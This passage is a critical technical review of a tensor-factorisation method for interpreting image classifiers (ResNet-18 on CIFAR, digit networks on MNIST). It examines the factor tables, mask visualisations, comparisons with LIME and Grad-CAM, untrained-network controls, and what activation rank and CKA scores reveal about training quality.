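In the main study of the method, Saini and Papalexakis trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The network classifies about 74% of images correctly, choosing from 100 classes. They factorised three of its layers together with the pixels, using 20 factors, and judged the result mainly by inspecting a series of pictures. Together, the pictures use all the factor matrices, and different pictures support different kinds of claim.

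### Top images and top classes

For the first picture, Saini and Papalexakis sorted each row of $F$ and displayed the 20 images with the largest weights. They then added up the row's weights by class to find the factor's top classes, did the same for the 20 superclasses, and named the factor after its top superclass. Neither the network nor the factorisation had used the superclass labels.

The 2022 paper prints ten of the 20 factors and omits the rest "for brevity". Saini and Papalexakis listed all 20 in their 2020 preprint. The ten that appear in both have the same numbers and classes, so they seem to come from the same fit.

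| Factor | Top classes | Name given | Printed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bed, television, wardrobe | household furniture | no |
| 1 | kangaroo, beaver, bear | large omnivores and herbivores | yes |
| 2 | mountain, castle, bridge | large man-made outdoor things | yes |
| 3 | willow, maple, pine, oak | trees | yes |
| 4 | shark, dolphin, whale | fish and aquatic mammals | yes |
| 5 | bee, beetle, spider | insects | yes |
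| 6 | tulip, rose, poppy | flowers | yes |
| 7 | oak, willow, maple, pine | trees | no |
| 8 | telephone, cockroach, cup | household electrical devices | no |
| 9 | hamster, cockroach, mouse | small mammals | no |
| 10 | boy, woman, girl, baby | people | yes |
| 11 | aquarium fish, trout | fish | yes |
| 12 | lawn mower, camel | large omnivores and herbivores | no |
| 13 | motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | vehicles 1 | no |
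| 14 | sea, plain, cloud, mountain | large natural outdoor scenes | yes |
| 15 | caterpillar, skunk, worm | reptiles | no |
| 16 | apple, orange, pear | fruit and vegetables | yes |
| 17 | hamster, raccoon, wolf | medium mammals | no |
| 18 | castle, house, wardrobe | large man-made outdoor things | no |
| 19 | plate, cup, bowl | food containers | no |

By a strict measure, a factor succeeds only if all its listed classes belong to a single superclass. Eight of the 20 factors in this table meet that standard: 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 16 and 19. The 2022 paper prints ten factors, including six of these eight, so its readers would see a success rate of 60% rather than the 40% for the full list. The oddest combinations, such as telephones with cockroaches and bicycles with tigers, are all among the ten factors it omits.

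Still, 40% is far more than chance would produce, since three classes picked at random share a superclass only about once in 800 tries. The groups therefore reflect something about the images or the network, but it is unclear which.

The names are less reliable than the groups. Factor 15 is called "reptiles", but none of its top classes is a reptile. This can happen because a superclass total sums the weights of five classes, so moderate weights on lizards, snakes and turtles can together exceed a high weight on skunks alone. Factor 2 is called "large man-made outdoor things", but its top class is mountains. "Large shapes against the sky" would fit its classes at least as well and would suggest something quite different about the network.

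Some of the mixed factors may also be better than they look. Telephones, cockroaches and cups often appear alone on a plain, pale background, and factor 8 may represent that. If so, it is a sensible factor, though no superclass corresponds to it. Kangaroos, beavers and bears come from three different superclasses, but they are all large brown mammals.

The top images are also extreme cases. Twenty lists of 20 images cover at most 400 of the 3,000, and the papers do not report how well the factors describe the rest.

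Saini and Papalexakis used 20 factors for the first network, which equals the number of superclasses, and ten for a second network trained on CIFAR-10, which equals the number of classes. They don't explain either choice. Someone with unlabelled images wouldn't have a known number of classes to use, and we don't know whether the flowers and the fruit would stay separate with 12 factors or split into several groups with 40.

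Even when there are as many factors as labels, the two do not match one to one. On CIFAR-100, trees, large omnivores and large man-made things are each the label for two factors, while large carnivores, non-insect invertebrates and the second group of vehicles are the label for none. On CIFAR-10, the top image is a horse for two of the ten factors and a bird for none. Birds may well have high weights in some factor, perhaps with aeroplanes because both appear against the sky, but the paper shows only the top image of each factor.

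### How far the factors overlap in each layer

The second picture uses the neuron matrices $O_j$ and asks whether two factors involve the same neurons. For columns $o_r$ and $o_s$ of one $O_j$, Saini and Papalexakis calculated the cosine similarity

$$
c_{rs}=\frac{o_r^{\top}o_s}{\|o_r\|\,\|o_s\|}.
$$

Since no entry is negative, the similarity ranges from 0, when the factors share no neurons, to 1, when their neuron weights are proportional. In the flower and sea example from the background section, the neuron columns were $(1,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,3,1)$, so their similarity is 0. If the sea factor also had a weight of 2 on the second neuron, the similarity would be 0.48.

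This gives a 20 by 20 table for each of the three layers. The diagonal entries are always 1 because every factor is identical to itself. The other entries shrink from the shallowest layer to the deepest, so the factors rely on increasingly separate sets of neurons.

Saini and Papalexakis used the eigenvalues of each table $C$ to condense it into a few numbers. If the 20 factors didn't overlap at all, $C$ would be the identity matrix and every eigenvalue would be 1. If every pair of factors had a similarity of 0.5, one eigenvalue would be 10.5 and the other 19 would be 0.5. Overlap therefore concentrates the total in the largest few eigenvalues. In this example, it raises the mean of the five largest from 1 to 2.5.

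This mean has to be limited to the largest eigenvalues, because the mean of all 20 is 1 whatever the overlap. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is always 20. One caption omits this limit and states that the average eigenvalue gets closer to 1 as the matrix gets closer to the identity, but the main text correctly refers to the mean of the first $K$. That mean falls with depth in the ResNet-18, and Saini and Papalexakis found the same in 2020 for VGG-11, a plainer network with 11 layers.

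Even the top-$K$ mean omits a good deal of detail. A largest eigenvalue of 2 can mean that two factors are identical and the other 18 entirely separate, or that every pair overlaps slightly, with a similarity of about 0.05. The full table distinguishes these cases, which matters to an analyst because the first suggests that one concept has been split in two.

The similarities may fall with depth because the network gradually separates kinds of object. Alternatively, early neurons may respond to edges and brightness, which nearly every photograph has, so every factor's column in the early layers contains a large common part. Deep neurons tend to fire for fewer images, and that alone would lower the similarities, whether or not the factors correspond to anything meaningful.

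There is independent support for the first explanation. In their 2021 work on subspace clustering, Saini and colleagues linked each image to the images that help to rebuild its activations, and measured whether the links stay within classes. Their measure was modularity,

$$
Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta_{ij},
$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between images $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the links at image $i$, $m$ is the total weight of all links, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two images have the same class and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight we would expect if links ignored class. Modularity rose with depth in a DenseNet-121 (a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones) on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also levelled off sooner in training for the early layers than for the deep ones,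 which ties the grouping in the deep layers to training and not just to the architecture. This is good evidence about the networks. It says less about the 20 factors, because Saini and colleagues did not use them.

### The mountain and the tulip

The remaining pictures concern individual photographs. Saini and Papalexakis examined two, a mountain (the top image of factor 2) and a tulip (the top image of factor 6).

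They began with the factor's small colour picture from the pixel matrices, which we can call its template. They kept the pixel locations where the template was above its median value and blanked out the others. Laying this mask over the photograph leaves the half of the image that the factor supposedly emphasises.

Factor 2's template is blue towards the top, green in the middle and red towards the bottom. This looks like an average landscape, with sky at the top, vegetation below it, and ground or buildings at the bottom. Factor 6's strongest pixels surround the body of the tulip and enclose its petals. Saini and Papalexakis consider this appropriate for a factor about flowers.

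However, a mask cut at the median keeps half of the template whether the object fills the frame or only a corner, and the mask is the same for every image of the factor. Objects in CIFAR photographs are usually near the middle, so a mask that covers the middle will contain the object most of the time. The tulip picture would be more persuasive if the paper also showed the mask on the factor's next 19 images, or compared it with a mask that keeps only the centre.

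The 2020 preprint uses a willow instead of the tulip. The template for factor 3, trees, is strongest in the right half of the frame. After applying it to the willow, Saini and Papalexakis concluded that the right half of the image was redundant and that the left half captured the contours, shapes and colours. This reverses the tulip interpretation, in which the strong pixels marked the important part of the picture. If both interpretations are acceptable, it is hard to imagine a mask that would count against the method.

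A more basic difficulty follows from the update rules. With $F$ fixed, the update for $P_i$ uses the pixel values and nothing from the network. The activations affect the template only by influencing which images have a high weight on the factor. The template therefore describes how bright each pixel tends to be in those images, not how important it is. For a black cat on a pale sofa, the cut at the median would keep the sofa rather than the cat.

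For the last visualisation, Saini and Papalexakis represented each image by its column of $F$ and found the roughly 30 images with the closest columns. They assigned each neighbour to its strongest factor and plotted the number of neighbours in each factor. The mountain image's neighbours include some from factors 3 and 7, which both correspond to trees. The tulip image's neighbours include some from factor 16, which corresponds to fruit and vegetables. Both overlaps are plausible, since mountains often have forests on them and fruit is often as brightly coloured as flowers.

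When one factor dominates an image, most of the neighbours in such a plot are almost certain to be dominated by the same factor, because Saini and Papalexakis used $F$ both to choose the neighbours and to describe them. Only the neighbours dominated by other factors add new information. The two examples are also the easiest possible cases, because each is the top image of its factor. The plot would probably be more useful for an image that the network misclassifies, since the neighbours might suggest what the network confused it with.

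### Stability when the penalty changes

When Saini and Papalexakis varied the penalty $\lambda_F$, the CKA scores were all high, as described earlier. The pattern is more interesting than the level, and it is easiest to see with the scores grouped by how much the penalty changed:

| Change in $\lambda_F$ | Pairs of values compared | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| tenfold | 1 and 0.1; 0.1 and 0.01; 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.96 for all three |
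| hundredfold | 1 and 0.01; 0.1 and 0.001 | 0.96 for the first, 0.95 for the second |
| thousandfold | 1 and 0.001 | 0.95 |

The score hardly depends on how far apart the penalties are. Perhaps most of the missing 0.04 comes from the random starting values rather than the penalty. Two runs with the same penalty and different seeds would settle this, but the paper does not include them.

It also does not vary the number of factors, the choice of layers, the sample of 3,000 images or the weights on the different matrices. Any of these could plausibly matter more than $\lambda_F$. The number of factors seems the most important, because it determines how finely the images can be divided.

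### Side by side with LIME and Grad-CAM

No earlier method does the same job, so Saini and Papalexakis compare their masks with three established methods for explaining a classifier's output. Each of the three takes one image and one class and highlights the regions that favour that class.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the network as a black box. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the probability $f(z)$ that the network gives the class for each altered image $z$. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ by minimising

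$$
\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 ,
$$

where $z'$ lists which patches are present and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to images that are closer to the original. The model can use only a limited number of patches, ten in one of their examples. Those with positive weights make up the explanation.

LIME also has limits. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of greyed-out patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting LIME introduces uncertainty into its explanations, so a LIME picture is not a fixed standard for comparison.

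Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, looks inside the network. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$. The method averages the gradients over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels:

$$
\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
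L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).
$$

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the score. The heat map is coarse because it has one value per position of the last layer. In the usual ResNet-18 for 32 by 32 pixel images, that layer has a 4 by 4 grid, so the method stretches 16 values over the whole image.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients favours patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three channels detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions. With a gradient of 1 at each of those positions, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the two smaller parts almost vanish from the map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and gives each position its own coefficient, so all three channels count equally in this example. This helps when a picture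 contains several objects of the same class.

Saini and Papalexakis could not get LIME to work on 32-by-32-pixel images, so they trained another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images enlarged to 128 by 128 and factorised that network. They show LIME's explanation and their own mask for the top image of each of six factors. They draw no conclusion about how well the two agree, and note only that LIME gets its patches from a separate algorithm, whereas the factorisation learns its templates from the data.

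The comparison with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ uses the CIFAR-10 network with ten factors. The two gradient methods, applied to the true-class score of each factor's top image, give very similar heat maps. The factor masks mostly cover the object, most clearly for the aeroplane and the frog, but for the cat and the truck they emphasise the background.

Saini and Papalexakis acknowledge these failures and say they are not trying to solve the same problem. The masks for the cat and the truck are roughly what we would expect from templates that record brightness. The successes are harder to interpret. Grad-CAM would produce a different map if the frog moved to the corner of the frame or if we asked about another class, while the factor's mask would stay the same. The agreement, judged by eye on ten photographs, could come largely from the frog being in the middle.

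Judging such pictures by eye has misled people before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of some explanation methods. The paper proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, from the output down, and checks whether the explanation changes. The second retrains the network on shuffled labels, which the network can only memorise, and makes the same comparison.

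Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive influences back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, even though the underlying values had changed a great deal. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks specially built with several objects in each picture, so failing on one dataset does not rule a method out. This dispute is about how to run the test, and factor templates have not yet been tested this way.

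### What pixels alone or an untrained network would give

The groups in the first table could be coherent because the photographs look alike, because the architecture groups them before any training, or because the network learned to group them. The groups are evidence of what the network learned only in the third case. The CIFAR-100 study could have tested the first explanation by factorising the pixels alone and the second by factorising an untrained network, but it did neither.

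The nearest thing to a control is a fit in the 2020 preprint that leaves out the pixels. Saini and Papalexakis showed CIFAR-100 images to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and factorised only the activations, with the group-sparsity penalty. One factor's top classes were woman, boy, girl, baby and man, and another's were cattle, elephant, camel and chimpanzee. So the method can find coherent groups without the pixels. When they repeated this kind of experiment in 2022 with the pixels included, the factors contained stranger mixtures, such as orange, flatfish and shark. Including the pixels may have made the factors depend more on colour and layout, but the preprint shows only 13 of its 20 factors, and the other seven may contain similar mixtures.

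CIFAR-10 has no class for people, so nobody had trained this network to recognise them. It still responded similarly to images of women, boys and babies. This could mean that the network had learned useful general features, or that grouping portraits requires very little learning.

Image clustering results give some idea of how well pixels alone can separate classes. *Contrastive Clustering* (2020) lists results for a version of NMF applied to the images, followed by ordinary clustering of the resulting weights. When each cluster is matched to its best-fitting class, 19.0% of CIFAR-10 images fall in the correct class and 11.8% of CIFAR-100 images in the correct superclass, compared with about 10% and 5% for guessing. The paper's own method, which trains a network without labels, reaches 79.0% and 42.9%. *Graph Contrastive Clustering* (2021) lists the same NMF figures, apparently carried over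 rather than measured again. *Exploring the Limits of Deep Image Clustering using Pretrained Models* (2023) concluded that pixel information alone cannot separate the superclasses.

This makes it unlikely that pixels explain the whole table. But those scores count every image, whereas the table depends on the images and classes with the largest weights, so a factorisation can score badly overall and still have 20 top images that look alike. The bluest photographs in CIFAR-100 are bound to include many seas, skies, sharks and dolphins, so factors 4 and 14 are weak evidence that the network contributed anything. Factor 10 is harder to explain by pixels, because boys, women, girls and babies have no single colour in common.

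Untrained networks are the more serious rival, because random filters still respond to edges and colours, and pooling still tolerates small shifts. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) reports that a classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, with random weights correctly classifies 12% of ImageNet images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would give 0.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares a small network before and after training on cats and automobiles. In a two-dimensional map of its features, an image's nearest neighbour has the same label about 62% of the time before training and 78% after. Guessing would give 50%, so over 40% of the trained network's improvement on chance was present before training.

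The closest evidence on the same architecture is in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022). Amid, Anil and colleagues took one output from each of 10,240 randomly initialised ResNet-18s and trained a linear classifier on these outputs. A map of the classifier's own outputs for CIFAR-10 showed the clusters of a fully trained ResNet-18, with roughly the same pairs of clusters close together. This overstates what factorising a single untrained network would find, because the classifier was trained with labels and 10,240 random networks contain far more information than one.

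The same problem has appeared with sparse autoencoders, a related method used on language models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few active features at a time, much as NMF rebuilds them from factors. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with trained weights and with random weights. In many settings, the features from both kinds of model received similar automatic scores for interpretability.

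*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. It argues that any finding about a trained network should be compared with the same analysis of a randomised one. It also suggests milder comparisons, such as with a network that has one block of layers randomised or one that is only partly trained.

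Repeating the multi-aspect factorisation on an untrained network would take less than 15 minutes a run. An analyst would put the same 3,000 images through a ResNet-18 with random weights, scale each matrix to the same overall size so that the pixels count equally in both runs, and fit 20 factors again. Somebody who did not know which network was which could then name the factors. The trained network has eight factors whose top classes all belong to one superclass. If random networks typically had one or two such factors, most of the table would reflect training, but if they had six or seven, it would mostly reflect the photographs and the architecture.

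## Experiments on networks trained badly on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which factors a well-trained network should have, so it is hard to say when a factor is wrong. A network with a deliberate fault gives a firmer test, and Saini and Papalexakis ran three such experiments in their first paper. They used the small digit classifier described earlier and trained each version for one epoch, a single pass through its training images.

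In the first experiment they reduced the amount of training data, and in the second they left out whole digits. In the third they used every digit but did not shuffle the images, so the network received all the 9s, then all the images of another digit, and so on. They tested every network on all ten digits.

| Experiment | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | 25% of MNIST | 83% |
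| | 50% | 89% |
| | 75% | 93% |
| | 100% | 95% |
| Missing digits | 0 only | 9% |
| | 0 to 4 | 50% |
| | 5 to 9 | 47% |
| | 0 to 9 | 93% |
| No shuffling | one digit at a time, 9 first | 9% |

For the first two experiments, Saini and Papalexakis factorised the test images together with the activations of both layers, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 factors, and plotted the RMSE against the number of factors. Every curve slopes downwards, since extra factors can only improve the best possible fit. Networks trained on less data or fewer digits had a lower error at every number of factors. The worse network therefore reaches a given error with fewer factors, which is what they mean when they say that its activations have a lower rank.

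Saini and Papalexakis also plotted the largest singular values of each layer's activations, which requires no coupled fit. The curves for the second layer differed clearly between the networks. The researchers concluded that a poorly trained network represents the images in far fewer dimensions.

Neither plot uses the labels of the test images. If the pattern held generally, someone could tell which of two networks was better trained using only unlabelled images. Saini and Papalexakis found the same pattern with a modified AlexNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their second workshop paper, they also mention consistent results for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks, but of these they plot only a VGG-11.

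### The heat map and the shared neurons

For the unshuffled network, Saini and Papalexakis fitted ten factors and drew each $O_j$ as a heat map, with neurons on one axis, factors on the other, and colour showing the weight. Few neurons have large weights on any factor, so Saini and Papalexakis describe the network as heavily underutilised.

The heat map covers only the faulty network, so it is hard to judge how much of its emptiness comes from the fault. The borders of MNIST images are black, so neurons near the edge of the grid have little to respond to even in a good network. NMF also tends to produce many small weights whatever the data. A heat map of a well-trained network would provide the needed comparison.

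The two papers also give different descriptions of the training fault. The first describes the class-by-class training above and adds that the network recognises most of the 9s. The second describes the network in the heat map as trained only on the digit 9. The 9% accuracy fits the second description better, because a network that learns one class after another usually forgets the early ones, and 9 came first. If the second description is right, the heat map shows the effect of missing classes and gives no evidence about shuffling.

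Saini and Papalexakis then compared the neurons that fire for different digits. In the final convolutional layer, the neurons active for 9 were also active for 1 and 6, and those active for 1 were also active for 7 and 9. The neurons for 7 and 2 overlapped in a similar way, while those for 0 differed from those for 3 and 8. Some of this makes sense, since 1, 7 and 9 all contain a long, nearly vertical stroke. But the same digits also overlap in their pixels, and Saini and Papalexakis did not check whether the network confuses digits that share neurons.

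### Other reasons for a lower error

The simplest alternative explanation is that the worse networks had weaker activations. RMSE scales with the activations, so halving every activation halves the error without changing any pattern. In the flower and sea example from the background section, one factor left an RMSE of 1.06. If the same neurons responded half as strongly, one factor would leave an RMSE of 0.53, even though the matrix would still contain two patterns, as distinct as before.

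Saini and Papalexakis used raw squared errors and do not mention correcting for the size of the activations. The activations could plausibly differ in size, because networks usually start with small random weights, and a network with a quarter of the data gets a quarter as many updates in one epoch, so its responses may not have grown as much. Smaller activations would also produce a lower error at every number of factors.

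The singular values could show whether the activations are only weaker or have a lower rank. Saini and Papalexakis plotted the values on a logarithmic axis, where weaker activations move the whole curve down and a lower rank makes it steeper. They report that the curves differ, but not whether they differ in height or slope.

A measure that ignores size would avoid the problem. One option is the fraction of the squared activations that the factors leave unexplained. Another is the effective rank, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, calculate from the singular values $\sigma_k$ as

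$$
\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l\sigma_l},
$$

apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability. If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $m$. For the flower and sea matrix it is 1.95, because there are two patterns of slightly unequal strength, and it stays at 1.95 when we halve the activations.

Another problem is that every network trained for one epoch, so the networks given less data were also trained less. The four networks in the first experiment may resemble one network at four points in the same run, and their curves would then mostly reflect early training rather than a shortage of data. Training the 25% network for four epochs would give it as many updates as the full one. None of these networks was close to fully trained, since small convolutional networks commonly reach about 99% accuracy on MNIST.

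The table also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The first two experiments both include a network trained on all the data, and its accuracy is 95% in one and 93% in the other. That difference is as large as the one between training on 75% and 100% of the data. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show which gaps between the RMSE curves are reliable.

A different weakness of the second experiment is that two of its "bad" networks are rather good. In the standard MNIST test set, 51% of the images show the digits 0 to 4 and 49% show 5 to 9. A network trained on only one of these halves cannot score higher than that half's share of the images. If Saini and Papalexakis's test images had a similar mix, the two networks trained on half the digits classified about 97% of their own digits correctly, which is better than the 93% of the network trained on all ten.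 Their lower rank suggests that they make fewer distinctions, which would help an analyst looking for missing classes, but it does not indicate poor training.

The network trained only on 0 is an extreme case because it can classify every training image correctly by always outputting 0. Training therefore need not change its filters much from their random starting values. It also received only about a tenth as many updates as the full network.

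### What happens to rank in a longer training run

Longer experiments show that rank does not always keep rising as a network improves. In *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Quélennec and colleagues (2024) wanted to save memory by storing compressed activations during training. They took MCUNet, a small network for devices with little memory, pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned its last four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Using a Tucker decomposition, a relative of the SVD for arrays with several axes, they recorded how many components they needed to keep a fixed share of the variance, such as 80%.

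The number of components needed rose gradually over the epochs, peaked and then declined. The size of the activations cannot explain this, because the threshold is a share of the total. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the variance begins in a few components, spreads to others, and then becomes concentrated again as the network learns to represent the images efficiently. They offer this as an intuition and do not test it. A network that needs 20 components could be before or after the peak, so we cannot tell from the number alone how far its training has progressed.

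Two papers from 2026 describe similar phases. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* followed fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. After a short initial phase, the effective rank of their features fell sharply, and it fell faster and further in larger networks. In the largest fully connected network, it shrank by a factor of up to 300. The effective rank calculation also includes the sizes of the weights, so it does not describe the activations alone.

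*Invariance before structure* (2026) studied networks that predict the next step of a sequence. Their internal states became less compressed until about epoch 10 and more compressed for the rest of training. Scrambling the targets in time prevented the networks from learning the sequence's real temporal structure. The early phase still occurred, but the later compression did not. Early changes in these networks were therefore a poor guide to whether they were learning their task. The 2018 digit networks were not trained beyond their first epoch.

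Long training can leave a network in an even simpler state. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) examined what happens when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* describes the four changes that make up the result, called neural collapse. The last layer's activations for all the training images of a class converge on a single point, the class average. These averages spread out until they are equally far from one another. The weights of the final classifier line up with the averages, and the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest.

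If a ten-class network collapsed completely, NMF with ten factors would reproduce the last layer's activations exactly, with one factor for each class and each image represented by only one factor. A perfectly trained digit network would then have no error in that layer at 10 factors, the smallest number that Saini and Papalexakis tried, and would look like the worst network under their rule.

Collapse is less complete in real networks. The 2018 experiments used test images and convolutional layers further from the output, so we would expect less collapse there. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that the feature layers researchers have inspected do not support the neural collapse hypothesis. But even partial collapse would reduce the number of factors as training improved.

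### Rank as a signal to stop training

Early stopping ends training when a network stops improving on images it has not trained on, and it normally requires labels for those images. In the second workshop paper, Saini and Papalexakis factorised a VGG-11 at each epoch and found that the RMSE followed the same trend as the test loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. They proposed using the RMSE, which requires no labels, to decide when to stop training or change the learning rate, and to predict when the network will begin to overfit.

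This result seems to conflict with the MNIST experiments, where the better networks had the higher RMSE. Test loss falls as a network improves, so an RMSE with the same trend would fall too. Saini and Papalexakis do not discuss the difference. The two results would be compatible if the MNIST networks were still in the rising phase that Nguyen and colleagues describe and the VGG-11 had passed its peak. The VGG-11's loss and RMSE curves may also mainly share sudden bends, since Saini and Papalexakis changed the learning rate at epochs 100 and 200, which could alter both the loss and the size of the activations at the same moment.

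*Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* reports that the usual early-stopping rules end training before the compression phase or just as it begins. (Compression there means losing information about the input, which is not the same as a lower rank.) The paper says that compression may be connected with overfitting, but that longer training sometimes improves a network's results on new data. A fall in the number of factors could therefore be a reason either to stop training or to continue.

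To test the proposal, a researcher could stop one copy of each network when the RMSE changes direction and another when the validation accuracy peaks, then compare their final accuracies. Saini and Papalexakis report no such comparison.

### When high rank is good and when low rank is good

The best evidence that high rank can indicate quality comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. A typical task is to give similar outputs to two differently cropped versions of the same photograph. The network could do this by giving every photograph the same output, so the training method has to prevent that. When the method partly fails, the outputs occupy only a few dimensions, and the network cannot distinguish some images that a later user may need to tell apart.

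Garrido and colleagues tested effective rank as a way to score networks without labels. They trained 110 models with five methods and measured how well simple classifiers performed on the models' representations across 11 datasets. Among models trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally did better. Choosing the training settings by effective rank gave nearly the same performance as choosing them with labels.

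They found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient. On a dataset of car models, the best network trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank. They also warned against using the score to compare different methods, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance. The 2018 papers did not limit their claim in this way.

Later work also treats low rank as a warning sign in self-supervised learning. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), networks with no safeguard against collapse had a low effective rank throughout training, while an explicit penalty against collapse usually kept it at a healthy level. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses effective rank as its main test for collapse, partly because rescaling the representations does not change it.

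A classifier trained with labels, by contrast, can discard distinctions that its labels don't require without losing accuracy. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives an example from small networks that show grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. In the transformers that made this transition, the effective rank of the input weights fell by about 60% after step 4,000, compared with 15% to 23% in the seven that never did. In simpler networks, it fell by 10.5% in those that learned to generalise and by about 1% in those trained on random labels, which they could only memorise. These results go against the idea that better networks have higher rank, although the ranks are of weights, not activations.

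A network can start with a high rank. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained language-model architectures on time series. A model with random starting weights began with activations spread almost evenly over all directions, and its effective rank then dropped rapidly in nearly every layer. An untrained network might therefore score better than a trained one.

The same paper suggests a narrower use for rank. When the researchers trained a model already trained on language further on time series, its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to about 25, and it became much worse at predicting text. Its rank on time series fell only moderately. Low rank on one kind of input may therefore be a sign that a network no longer distinguishes inputs of that kind. An analyst could check for missing classes by comparing the rank of one network's activations for each digit,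 which would be fairer than comparing different networks.

A high effective rank is usually a good sign in a self-supervised network whose later uses are unknown. In a classifier near the end of its training, a low rank in the last layers may mean the network has discarded information it does not need. Earlier in a classifier's training, a rising rank can accompany improvement, as it may have done on MNIST.

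### Rank and intrinsic dimension

Much of the disagreement about "low-dimensional" representations comes from two different meanings of dimension. The rank is the number of linear directions needed to span the data, while the intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to specify where an image lies within the data. In a set of photographs of one digit at every angle of rotation, the angle alone identifies each photograph, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But different pixels are bright at different angles, so a factorisation may need dozens of factors to reproduce all the photographs.

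Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated this quantity in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. In trained networks it was far smaller than the number of neurons, rising in the early layers and falling towards the output. Its value in the last hidden layer predicted test accuracy. They did not see these patterns in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels. They concluded that networks which generalise transform their data into low-dimensional shapes that need not be flat.

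Ansuini and colleagues could not find the effect with linear estimates such as principal components analysis. NMF also counts flat directions, so their result neither confirms nor refutes a result based on the number of factors, even though it at first looks like the reverse of the 2018 claim.

The two measures can move in opposite directions in one network. *IdEst* (2026) found that the intrinsic dimension fell while the effective rank rose during training with DINO, a self-supervised method. The paper's explanation is that a good representation describes images with few underlying quantities, but spreads that information evenly over many directions to avoid collapse.

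Intrinsic dimension cannot easily replace rank, however, because it is hard to estimate from a limited number of images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate by a large factor can make a many-dimensional shape appear to have only one dimension. A network that undoes the stretch would then seem to add dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that all the earlier studies found different intrinsic dimensions in different layers. The RMSE in the 2018 experiments, by contrast, combines both layers and the pixels in one number.

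### How CKA can mislead

By 2025, Saini and Papalexakis's group had turned from counting factors to comparing how layers and networks relate the same images to one another. CKA, the usual tool for this, has weaknesses that also affect their earlier results.

As noted earlier, ordinary CKA, with plain products as the similarities, gives most weight to the strongest directions. If two centred activation matrices have squared singular values $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, with matching directions over the images $v_i$ and $w_j$, then

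$$
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(v_i^{\top}w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .
$$

Suppose a layer has two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, so their $\lambda$ values are 100 and 1. If we delete the second direction, the score between the old and new versions of the layer is 0.99995, even though that direction might have been the only one that distinguished cats from dogs.

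CKA can also fall a long way when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered what happens when we copy a layer's activations, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the images where they are, and move the rest a very long way in one direction. If $S$ is the group that stays put, the score between the original and the copy approaches

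$$
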